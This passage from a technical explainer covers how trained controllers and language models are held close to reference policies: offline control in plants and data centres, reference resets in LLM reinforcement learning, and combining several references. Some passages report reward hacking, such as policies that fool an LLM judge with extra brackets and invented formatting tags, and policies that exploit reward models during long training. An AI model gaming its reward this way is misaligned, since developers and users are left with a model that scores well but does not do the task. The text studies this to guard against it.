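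MOOSE achieved a return of −64 when it learned from a log of entirely random actions, almost as good as when it learned from the optimized controller. On this benchmark, wide coverage in the log could largely make up for the lack of a competent controller. A real plant could not run on random actions, but engineers might get some of the benefit from small, planned variations that operators consider safe.

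BRAC did worse than MOOSE on every log except the one from the bad controller with no random actions, where both did badly. The paper suggests that BRAC's model of the old policy, a modified bell curve, was the wrong shape for these logs. Suppose a controller always sets a valve to 60, and engineers replace 60% of its actions with random positions between 0 and 100. The best-fitting ordinary bell curve is centred at 54 with a standard deviation of 23. Under that curve, the valve would be within one point of 60 about 3% of the time, but in the log it is there 41% of the time.

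BRAC also estimates the divergence from samples, which the paper suggests made its results more erratic. The shape of the fitted curve cannot explain BRAC's poor results on logs with no random actions. When a controller always takes the same action in the same state, the curve fitted to its logs has almost no width, so an exploding penalty may have contributed to those results, but the experiment didn't test this.

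BRAC did better on two of three simulated robots, beating MOOSE on one and coming second on the other. Most of the recorded actions for all three robots had bell-shaped noise. The two better results fit the suggestion about shape, but BRAC did very badly on the third robot.

### Closeness in actions and in plant states

A controller can stay close to the operators' actions and still take the plant to states they never would. Suppose a 10,000-litre tank has a steady outflow of 100 litres a minute, and operators set the inflow every minute to keep the tank half full. They set it below the outflow by 0.1 litres a minute for each percentage point the level is above 50%, and above the outflow by the same amount for each point below. Their settings also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 litres a minute. The level stays between 47% and 53% more than 99% of the time.

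Suppose a new controller copies the operators but always adds one litre a minute. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision, because the extra litre is small compared with the operators' own variation. But a steady bias accumulates over time, while random variations largely cancel out. The average level passes 53% after about six hours and settles at 60%, where the correction offsets the extra inflow.

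The divergence between the old and new distributions of tank level is 40 nats, about 2,000 times the divergence per decision. If the true limit were 58%, the small penalty on actions would barely indicate that the controller would exceed it. An estimated reference would also be unreliable at 60%, because the operators left no records at that level. SPIBB would have a similar problem in a new state, because it relies on record counts, which provide no evidence about that state.

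*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the same problem in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can stay close to the reference's actions while blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

They instead penalize changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. Their main measure is the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old visiting frequency over the new policy's visits, then subtracts one. It penalizes large departures much more than KL divergence does, because a combination that becomes 100 times as common enters the average as 100, whereas KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6.

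They also prove a guarantee about the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the states and actions that the reference visits. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, the proxy must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. Engineers can measure the proxy's gain, but to estimate the correlation they need an independent check on what they really want. The paper shows that almost none of the penalties on actions alone can give such a general guarantee.

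The table compares the two approaches in three simulations. All figures are true rewards, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
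| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, penalizing departures from the reference's actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference. Penalizing departures in the state-action pairs visited achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Most of the difference between the two penalties came from measuring visits instead of actions, because a KL penalty on visits scored −48.9. Penalizing differences in visited states alone was less reliable. In traffic control, the χ² version of that penalty scored −2.18, barely better than the reference.

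Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, which engineers at a plant usually could not do. They also trained the policies in simulators and used a second network to estimate how the visited states had changed. Engineers with only a log would need a model of the plant to predict which states a policy would visit. MOOSE uses a learned simulator for this, running each candidate policy through it and penalizing unfamiliar combinations along the way.

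The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single response, because its response doesn't affect which prompt it receives. The distinction matters when a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because each action affects the inputs it receives next.

A penalty on visited states can also block useful changes. If the tank would work better at 60%, the controller has to leave the old band to learn this. A cooling system may save energy by letting a room get slightly warmer than its operators have kept it.

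### Coal plants and server rooms

Some controllers trained on logged records have been used in working plants. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that four coal-fired power stations in China have used to improve combustion. Its designers trained it on one or two years of records from each generating unit, with readings from more than 700 sensors. At the first two stations, it recommends settings for about 70 to 100 control variables, and operators apply them.

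DeepThermal has no reference policy. It learns a simulator of the unit and uses two tests to decide how far to trust each simulated step:

1. It adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs. If the predictions change too much, it discards the step.
2. It estimates how common the combination of state and action is in the log. If the combination is too rare, it keeps the step but reduces its reward.

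In the second test, it divides the reward by 1 + κ · (threshold − estimated density), where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ at 5, a combination that falls 0.2 below the threshold loses half its reward. The controller can therefore use settings that operators seldom chose if the simulator is stable there and the benefit is large enough. Combinations above the threshold are not penalized, even if the action would be very unusual for a particular crew.

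The paper gives results for two of the stations. At Nanning, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points in tests at three power levels. At Langfang, the largest increases were 0.56, 0.65 and 0.51 points. These are useful gains if they last. The paper estimates that a half-point gain at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

The baseline was the same unit's efficiency at the start of each test, and most tests lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. No comparable unit ran without the recommendations, so some of the change could have come from changes in the coal or normal drift. Reporting the maximum also favours the system. If efficiency readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest of 60 will be about 0.23 points above their average even when nothing has changed. The improvements in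 exhaust temperature and unburned carbon at Langfang are supporting evidence, but a longer comparison would be more convincing.

In a longer trial, the controller from Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran for a total of 2,000 hours in a working data center. It reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14% to 21% and broke no safety or operating limits.

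This method uses physics to get more out of limited logs. It learns a model of how heat and air move through the server room, with the time-reversal symmetry of the underlying physics built into the model's structure. The policy then learns from the model's compressed description of the room. If the physical structure is right, the model's predictions should remain useful somewhat further from the recorded states than an unrestricted network's would.

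A percentage saving also depends on how wasteful the earlier control was. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, modelled the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, whose pumps ran at fixed seasonal settings. The water flow was 2.9 times the minimum safe rate, and reducing it alone saved about 20% of the energy in their simulation. A controller that learned to do this would show a large saving over the existing settings, but a much smaller one over a simple rule that adjusts the flow to the heat load.

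*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from DeepMind, Google and Trane, reports smaller savings in other live trials, about 9% and 13% at two sites. These figures are hard to compare with the 14% to 21% because the buildings and baselines differ. The paper lists learning from offline data as one of the main difficulties.

Most of the field has less evidence than either project. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data-center control based on their abstracts. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five tested them on physical equipment or in a working facility.

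### Adjusting closeness while the controller runs

Engineers who train from logs must choose how closely the new controller follows the old behaviour, usually before they can test it on the plant. LION, the method from Siemens in which an operator sets this with a dial, postpones the choice until the controller is running. Swazinna and colleagues train one policy that takes the dial's position, λ, as an input alongside the plant's state. For each λ between 0 and 1, the policy learns to maximize

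λ · predicted reward − (1 − λ) · (distance from the old action)².

The researchers train the policy in several learned models of the plant and use the lowest predicted reward at each step. They sample values of λ near 0 and 1 most often because they found that the behaviour at these extremes was harder for the policy to learn than the behaviour in between.

Estimation error caused a problem even at λ = 0, where only imitation counts. The policy copied the network that imitated the old controller, but in the learned models the policy reached states that weren't in the real records. Copying the network in those states pulled the policy away from the records. The researchers therefore added a separate penalty for differing from the recorded actions when λ is 0.

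Equal steps on the dial can change the behaviour by unequal amounts. With the reward from the earlier valve example, where the old position is 60 and the best is 70, LION's formula without rescaling gives a position of 60.9 at λ = 0.5, 64.7 at 0.9 and 69.1 at 0.99. LION rescales rewards to make them comparable with the distance penalty, which should reduce this unevenness but can't remove it for every plant. Small steps are safest where the behaviour changes fastest, but the operator may not know in advance where that is.

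The dial also controls closeness in actions, so slow changes in the plant's state can mislead the operator. If an operator turned the dial up every hour on the tank with the one-litre bias, the level would still be in its usual band after five adjustments. By the time the level left the band, the operator might have allowed a much larger bias.

Turning the dial back to zero restores the old actions at once, but the tank level takes time to recover. With the tank at 60%, the operators' gentle correction would take about 17 hours to remove 63% of the excess. During those hours, the controller would be imitating the operators at levels for which there are no records of their actions.

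## Resetting or moving the reference during training

LION's dial changes how closely a controller follows its reference, but not the reference itself. Developers of language models often keep the penalty strength fixed and instead replace the reference, partway through training, with a recent copy of the policy they are training. This reference reset lets the policy move much further from its first reference than the penalty seems to allow.

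### Why a fixed reference can stall learning

A regularized policy stops changing when the penalty for making a response more common cancels the reward for doing so. In the three-response example at β = 1, this happens when the highest-scoring response, C, reaches about 4%. C still earns 2 points more than the vague response, A, but C is now 4.3 times as common as under the reference, while A is only 0.58 times as common. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those two numbers is 2, so the penalty cancels the whole difference in reward and more training would not change the policy.

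A fixed reference is a problem when developers trust the reward and want training to continue. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reasoning models trained with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. It explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference in such a long run, so the researchers renewed the reference every 400 steps to balance room for exploration against stability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it had 26 references, counting the base model.

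### A hard reset and a moving average

A hard reset works as follows:

1. Copy the starting model and freeze the copy as the reference.
2. Train the policy for a set number of steps, with a penalty for departing from that copy.
3. Copy the policy's current weights into the reference. The measured divergence drops to zero, whatever it had reached.
4. Go back to step 2.

A moving average changes the reference a little after every training step:

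new reference weights = α · policy weights + (1 − α) · old reference weights.

With α = 0 the reference never moves, and with α = 1 it is always a copy of the current policy. The update averages the networks' weights, not their probabilities. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) treats this as reasonable because both networks start from the same weights.

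The settings tested for the two kinds of update restrain the policy very differently. With a soft update at α = 0.6, the reference trails the policy by two-thirds of a step on average. With a hard reset every 512 steps, it trails by about 256 steps on average.

Both reference updates differ from the limit that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the 2017 algorithm from which GRPO derives, places on each policy update. PPO compares the current policy with the "old policy" that generated the latest batch of responses. Once training has raised a good response's probability by more than a factor of 1 + ε, the objective doesn't reward raising it further on that batch. The current policy then generates the next batch and becomes the old policy for it, so the probability can rise by that factor again. With ε = 0.2, a response could rise from 1% to 79% in 24 batches. PPO's limit therefore controls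 how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves overall, which the reference controls.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used both a reference policy and a limit on how far single updates could move from the old policy. The reference was replaced every 400 training steps. Each large batch supplied 16 steps, so each reference lasted for 25 old policies. The limit on single updates can also be very loose. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the clipping parameter ε was 10, so a probability could rise to 11 times its value under the old policy before the limit took effect.

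### Five rounds at β, or one round at β/5

Suppose that training reaches its optimum before each reset, and that the reward and β never change. Let π₀ be the first reference. The first round ends at

π₁(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z₁.

After the reset, π₁ is the reference, so the second round ends at

π₂(a) = π₁(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z₂ = π₀(a) · exp(2·r(a)/β) / (Z₁·Z₂).

Every round multiplies by the same exponential factor. After i rounds,

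πᵢ(a) = π₀(a) · exp( r(a) / (β/i) ) / (Z₁ · … · Zᵢ).

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to 1, so this is exactly the optimum of a single round with penalty strength β/i. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same derivation. (Three of them also wrote the earlier paper on reweighting a reward model's comparisons.)

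The table continues the three-response example at β = 1. The last two columns give the divergence, in nats, from that round's reference and from the first reference.

| Rounds completed | A | B | C | From this round's reference | From the first reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 34.6% | 61.1% | 4.3% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% | 0.14 | 0.58 |
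| 3 | 4.8% | 62.8% | 32.4% | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 41.2% | 57.7% | 0.14 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.8% | 79.0% | 0.10 | 3.31 |

The fourth row is the same as the result of one round with β = 0.25. After five rounds, C has about 79% of the probability. It reaches that probability whether it is an excellent answer or nonsense that the reward model scores too highly, because only its reward enters the formula.

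The cumulative drift, which is the policy's distance from the first reference, is also much larger than the sum of the divergences in each round. No round moves the policy more than 0.15 nats from its current reference, and the five divergences add up to 0.68 nats, but the policy ends 3.31 nats from the first reference. A developer who wants to know the cumulative drift has to keep the first reference and measure against it directly.

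If training always reached the optimum, a developer could skip the resets and choose a smaller β. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would not have needed even a smaller β, because its β was 0.001 and the optimum in the first round already multiplied the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000). Any benefit from its 25 resets must therefore have come from how training approached the optimum. The paper reports no run without resets, so the size of any benefit is unclear.

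### Trust-region DPO

Gorbatovski's team applied both updates to DPO and called the result trust-region DPO. In the earlier DPO example, a pair's weight fell from 0.5 to 0.12 as the policy's margin rose above the reference's. A reset restores the weight to 0.5, so training on the pair can move the policy further.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue for resets because the loss becomes nearly flat as those weights fall, which they suggest makes a common side effect of DPO hard to reverse late in training. DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely, and the freed probability goes to text that appears in neither. In a small artificial problem that they ran 100 times, ordinary DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the data, while both kinds of update reduced the probability of those sequences.

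They then trained Llama 3 8B models on UltraFeedback, using α = 0.8 for the moving average and resetting the reference every 32 steps in the hard version. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, which also uses a GPT-4 model as judge.

| Starting model and benchmark | Fixed reference | Moving average | Hard reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
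| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

The gains are large for the base model but small for the instruction-tuned model, whose gains on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error. The fixed-reference scores come from another group's published results with the same setup, so details of the training runs could explain some of the difference.

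In direct comparisons on older Pythia models, results depended on model size and the type of update. For summaries by the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a GPT-4 judge chose the hard-reset version over ordinary DPO by 49% to 41%, but chose ordinary DPO over the moving-average version by 48% to 40%.

The team also tested whether a smaller β would work as well as moving the reference. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β and plotted the quality of its dialogue against its divergence from the first reference, the supervised checkpoint. Near that checkpoint, ordinary DPO and the versions with a moving reference performed about equally well. Further away, ordinary DPO began to deteriorate, while the moving-reference versions maintained their quality and reached a higher peak, though at a greater divergence from the checkpoint.

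### Eight training runs at NVIDIA

Developers have a stronger reason to continue reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, because they trust the reward more. Liu, Diao and colleagues (*Scaling Up RL*, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They found that the penalty could come to dominate the loss as training went on, progressively shrinking the policy's updates.

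This is puzzling at first, because β was only 0.0001. A policy 100 nats from its reference would lose just 0.01 of reward, while a correct mathematical answer earns 1. One possible explanation is GRPO's approximate penalty, which pulls too weakly on tokens that the policy has made more common and far too strongly on tokens that it has made rarer. If the policy gives a token one ten-thousandth of its reference probability, the correct pull is proportional to log 10,000, or 9.2, but GRPO's is proportional to 9,999. Multiplied by β, that is about 1, the size of the reward for a correct answer. The policy seldom samples such tokens, but a large batch of long responses will contain a few.

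The team divided training into eight successive runs and reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The clearest case is the second run. The score on programming problems had dropped sharply when the team extended the first run without a reset, but validation scores kept rising after they reset the reference and continued with the same data and settings.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of resetting the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size and direction of each update. Stale averages can also destabilize training, and *Scaling Up RL* has no run that reset only the reference or only the optimizer state. Later runs also added training data, penalized answers that never ended, sampled more responses per question and allowed longer answers.

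The final model scored about 15 percentage points higher than the starting model on mathematics, 14 on coding and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model had often ignored. These results show that a small model can keep improving through a long series of resets, but not how much it would have improved with a fixed reference and a fresh optimizer.

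### When resets beat a weaker penalty

Ackermann's team tested resets in a more controlled setting, training models to summarize Reddit posts. Instead of human annotators, they used a large "gold" reward model to label the pairs for training a smaller reward model and to judge the final summaries against those in the dataset. This let them measure the proxy reward and the "true" reward separately. They tuned β for each method and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives win rates.

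| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets raised three models' scores by 8 to 16 points but did not help the fourth, which already had the highest score. With DPO, resets made almost no difference, unlike in the results for trust-region DPO on Llama 3.

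Resets worked better than a weaker fixed penalty, although the two should have matched under the β/i formula. The researchers compared Pythia 1B with resets at β = 0.3 against the same model with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, the equivalent strength after five rounds. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards at about the predicted point, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. No constant β matched the resets. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the first reference gave better results than a constant β, but worse results than resetting.

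The formula describes only where training would end, and the updates along the way differed between these runs. At the start of each round, the gradient (the direction and size of the next update) was large and the reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient kept shrinking, along with the reward model's errors on the policy's own responses. The next round started from responses that the reward model judged more accurately, and the new reference kept the policy near them, which a smaller β with the original reference does not do.

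Ackermann and colleagues use the idea of sharp peaks to explain the link between small gradients and accurate rewards. Suppose a reward model scores two nearly identical summaries 1 and 4. If readers would rate them about the same, at least one score must be badly wrong. A policy that depends on such a jump sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change in its weights greatly reduces the reward. Training past the point where reward levels off tends to move the policy to a flatter region. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which holds strictly for text. A reward model could also be wrong over a wide, flat region.

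This account explains why frequent resets may not help much. The team got better results from longer rounds, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute. The account might also explain the null result with DPO, which has no separate reward model with peaks to exploit.

Resets worked less well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers. On this dataset, the team also tried gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients directly, without a reference policy.

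| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets did worse than the fixed reference at two of the three sizes, although the gap at 1.5 billion parameters is too small to matter. The researchers repeated the whole procedure for that size three times, with a new supervised checkpoint and reward model each time. Resets did worse in two repetitions and better in the one with the most accurate reward model. The averages were 30.6% with resets and 30.4% without. Results with resets ranged from 22% to 42% across repetitions, a far larger spread than the average difference between the methods.

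If resets work because they lead to flatter peaks, a developer can seek flatter peaks directly without moving the reference. Gradient regularization gave the best result at every size in this table, though resets beat it by 2 points in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

### Training with no reference

The more often a developer resets the reference, the closer training comes to having no reference. The KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy and reference agree, and its slope there is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the first update after a reset. If the developer resets after every update, the penalty never has an effect. The β/i formula has the same limit, because β/i goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

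According to Ackermann's team, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. The newer GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were also trained without it. Policies trained without the penalty still tend to stay near their starting point, which Lambert attributes to learning from their own samples. But nothing in the objective brings the policy back after it has moved.

*Scaling Up RL* argues for keeping a small penalty. The researchers think the argument for removing it applies mainly to base models, which have to change a great deal, whereas they started from a model that could already reason. Without a penalty or other safeguards, their model's output quickly lost variety. A small penalty (β = 0.0001) slowed that loss, as did a rule that let unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

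The type of reward probably matters more than the age of the model. Ackermann's team trained two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics problems with two rewards. One came from a program that checked the answer against the correct one. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. Both also included points for formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

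| Reward and model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, the penalty did not help one model and lowered the other's accuracy by 8 points. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty. Policies trained without it learned to confuse the judge, for example with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers did not tune the penalty strength, so a better β might have narrowed some of the gaps, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 points.

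Training can also go wrong when a program computes the reward. On harder competition problems, a model trained without regularization kept improving on the easiest fifth of the questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000. A developer who watched only average accuracy could easily miss this small loss.

DeepSeek's researchers used a moving reference but still treated programmatic and preference-based rewards differently. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on programmatic rewards for all 10,400 steps. In the last stage of training *DeepSeek-R1*, they used preference-based reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the policy to exploit them. With a moving reference, the number of steps can become the real limit on how far the policy moves.

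### Moving the reference in offline control

Engineers who train a controller from a fixed set of records can also move its reference. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) starts with the policy that produced the records as the reference. In each round, the method estimates the long-run value of each action, assuming the controller follows the current policy afterward. It then trains a new policy to choose more valuable actions while staying close to the current one. The new policy becomes the reference for the next round.

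The β/i formula doesn't apply exactly because the method re-estimates the values in every round. An early action may become worth more once the policy has learned to follow it with good actions. This lets the controller combine good parts of different runs.

The first rule of inheritance survives any number of rounds. An action with zero probability under the original policy still has zero probability after a thousand updates. Hu and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of situations and actions, the method approaches the best policy that uses only actions from the records. After t rounds the remaining shortfall is at most

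1/(1 − γ)² · √( 2·log(A) / t ),

where γ is the discount on future rewards and A is the number of actions. The guarantee is slow to become useful. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, and it takes about 28,000 rounds for the bound to fall to 1.

The theory also fails in practice if engineers follow it literally. With neural networks, each round makes only a few imperfect updates, so the new policy can choose actions slightly outside the recorded ones. The next round uses that policy as if it were a safe reference and may move further from the data. When the researchers let the reference move freely, the method performed poorly. Their working version also penalizes the policy for leaving the original data.

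On 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, this version averaged 79.5 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. A standard method that is identical except that it lacks the moving reference averaged 67.5. On six maze tasks that require combining parts of different runs, the average was 69 with the moving reference and 27 without it. The moving reference helped most when the recorded policy was mediocre. On one robot, it raised the score from 48 to 64 with mediocre records and made no difference with expert ones.

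All these tests took place in simulation, and the best balance between the two penalties varied. When the penalty for leaving the data was too weak, the policy improved early in training but could perform poorly by the end. Engineers who have only logged data might not notice the later decline.

### Retraining on a controller's own logs

A plant's reference can also move without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose engineers train a controller using a model of the operators as the reference, install it, and retrain it a year later on the latest records. Those records now show the controller's actions instead of the operators', so fitting a new reference to them resets the reference to the installed controller.

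In the earlier valve example, operators centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 2, and the best position was 70. The first controller centres on 64.4. If engineers retrain four more times, each time on the latest controller's log, the fifth controller centres on 68, so the repeated resets remove most of the operators' error.

But the spread has also shrunk, from 2 to 0.9, because each controller is more consistent than its reference. The reference therefore looks more certain, although there is no new evidence from the plant. If a repair then moves the best position back to 60, the next retraining moves the valve only from 68 to 66.9. If the log still had the operators' spread, retraining would move the valve to 64.4.

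Rare responses can disappear altogether. If operators took some action in 10% of cases and the controller takes it in 1%, the controller's log may contain no examples of it. A reference based on counts would then rule the action out for every later controller. The operators' records would still include it, so engineers have a good reason to keep those records and use them in each retraining.

The pond controller in Almería also retrained on its own data, though without a reference. Its eight-day trial was too short to show what repeated retraining does over several years.

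### Small steps that nobody approved as a whole

Many organizations review changes by comparing each new version with the last one. Suppose a crew runs a vessel at an average of 92 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2, and the safe limit is 100. The reward rises by 0.2 for each extra degree and does not account for damage from overheating. After each round of training, the engineers install the new controller, record its operation and use that log as the next reference. At β = 1, each round raises the average by 0.8 degrees and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

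At every review, the change is less than half the ordinary variation in temperature and the divergence is only 0.08 nats, so a reviewer could reasonably accept it. After five rounds, the average is 96 degrees, and the vessel spends about 33 minutes a day above its limit, compared with less than three seconds a day under the crew. The operators accepted five small changes without ever being asked whether the vessel should run at 96 degrees.

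The divergence from the crew is now 2 nats. Divergence grows with the square of the distance, so this is 25 times that of a single round, while the reviewed divergences add up to only 0.4 nats. A tighter limit on each update would delay the problem but not remove it, as with the repeated corrections to the engine table.

Language model developers face a similar gap between the size of each step and the total change. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reward correct answers less when the reasoning is longer. This can teach a model to stop before it has reasoned properly, so they add a KL penalty and refresh the reference at regular intervals. One 7-billion-parameter model solved grade-school problems with the same accuracy using 22% fewer tokens. The refreshed reference is meant to prevent a single large drift, but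 it doesn't limit the total from many small ones.

Elastic Resets, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, moves the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy's weights with a moving average of its recent weights, then restarts that average from the initial model, so the initial model continues to influence the policy throughout training.

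In a plant, a simpler precaution is to compare each new controller with the last one operators approved after a full review, and to update that standard only after another full review. With the vessel, an alarm set at 0.5 nats from the crew's policy would sound in the third round, at 94.4 degrees. The alarm only detects drift, so engineers who want to limit it during training would need a second, fixed reference alongside the moving one.

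## Using several references at once

The objective can penalize divergence from several reference policies at once, each with its own weight. A developer can therefore combine a fixed reference with a moving one, or a previous release with a new supervised checkpoint. How the references combine depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence, and the two orders lead to very different policies.

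### The geometric mean and the average

Take two references, with weight α on the first and 1 − α on the second. In the usual order, with the trained policy π first, the combined divergence is

α · KL(π ‖ ref₁) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ ref₂) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / [ ref₁(a)^α · ref₂(a)^(1−α) ] ).

The product in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean. Let C be its sum over all actions, and divide by C to get a proper distribution, geo. The right-hand side becomes

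KL(π ‖ geo) + log(1/C).

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the two penalties act exactly like one penalty toward geo. The optimum is geo(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, as with any single reference. The same steps work for any number of references, as long as at least one action has positive probability under all of them. The constant log(1/C) is the smallest combined divergence any policy can achieve. It is zero when the references agree and grows as they differ more.

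With the references first, the combined divergence is KL(avg ‖ π) plus a constant, where avg(a) = α · ref₁(a) + (1 − α) · ref₂(a) is the ordinary weighted average of their probabilities. The optimum also changes form. A small increase in π(a) gains r(a) + β · avg(a)/π(a), and at the optimum this gain is the same number μ for every action the references take. Therefore

π(a) = β · avg(a) / (μ − r(a)),

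with μ set so that the probabilities sum to 1.

This penalty keeps every action that any reference takes, because dropping one would make the divergence infinite. But it only weakly limits new behaviour, so it protects poorly against responses that exploit the proxy reward. In the three-response example at β = 1, response C rises from 1% to 4% under the usual penalty and to about 33% under the reversed one. Even if the references never gave response C and gave A that 1% instead, the reversed penalty would let C reach about 30%.

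A developer who wants the average without this weakness can use it as the reference in the usual order, KL(π ‖ avg). The policy can then take any action that at least one reference takes, and no others. The pooled model of a plant's operators is one such reference.

Some evidence also supports the usual order with a single reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested both orders on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, and the usual order worked better. The paper's explanation is that the reversed penalty keeps the output more varied than is useful for mathematics.

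### One reference can veto an action

If any reference gives an action zero probability, so does the geometric mean. A very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose a new supervised checkpoint calls a calculator on half of its arithmetic questions, while the previous release, which predates the calculator, gives that call a probability of one in a million. With equal weights, the geometric mean calls the calculator 0.1% of the time and the average calls it 25% of the time. For the call to become as likely as answering from memory, its reward must be higher by 6.9β under the geometric mean and by 1.1β under the average.

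The numbers are the same if the action is inventing a source, but in that case the veto is useful. The geometric mean removes both flaws and skills that only some of the references have, while the average keeps them. Neither removes a flaw that all the references share.

For a plant, the two valve habits show the problem most clearly. One operator's settings centre on 40 and the other's on 60, both with a standard deviation of 2. The equal-weight geometric mean is a bell curve centred on 50 with the same standard deviation. About 99% of settings drawn from it fall between 45 and 55, a range the operators almost never use. The single bell curve fitted to their pooled records was also centred on 50, but it was five times as wide, so it gave much more probability to settings near 40 and 60.

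The penalty favours this middle position. A policy centred on 50 is 12.5 nats from each operator. A policy that copies one operator exactly is 0 nats from that operator and 50 from the other, an average of 25. If 50 makes the pipe vibrate, copying either operator scores better only if the vibration lowers the reward by more than 12.5β.

The average keeps both habits, and the reward determines how often the policy follows each. If the reward rises by 0.1 for each point the valve opens and β = 1, a policy regularized toward the average stays near 60 about 88% of the time, while one regularized toward the geometric mean moves only from 50 to 50.4.

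Blending does no harm where the settings in between also work, as they do for the dryer if the three effects add.

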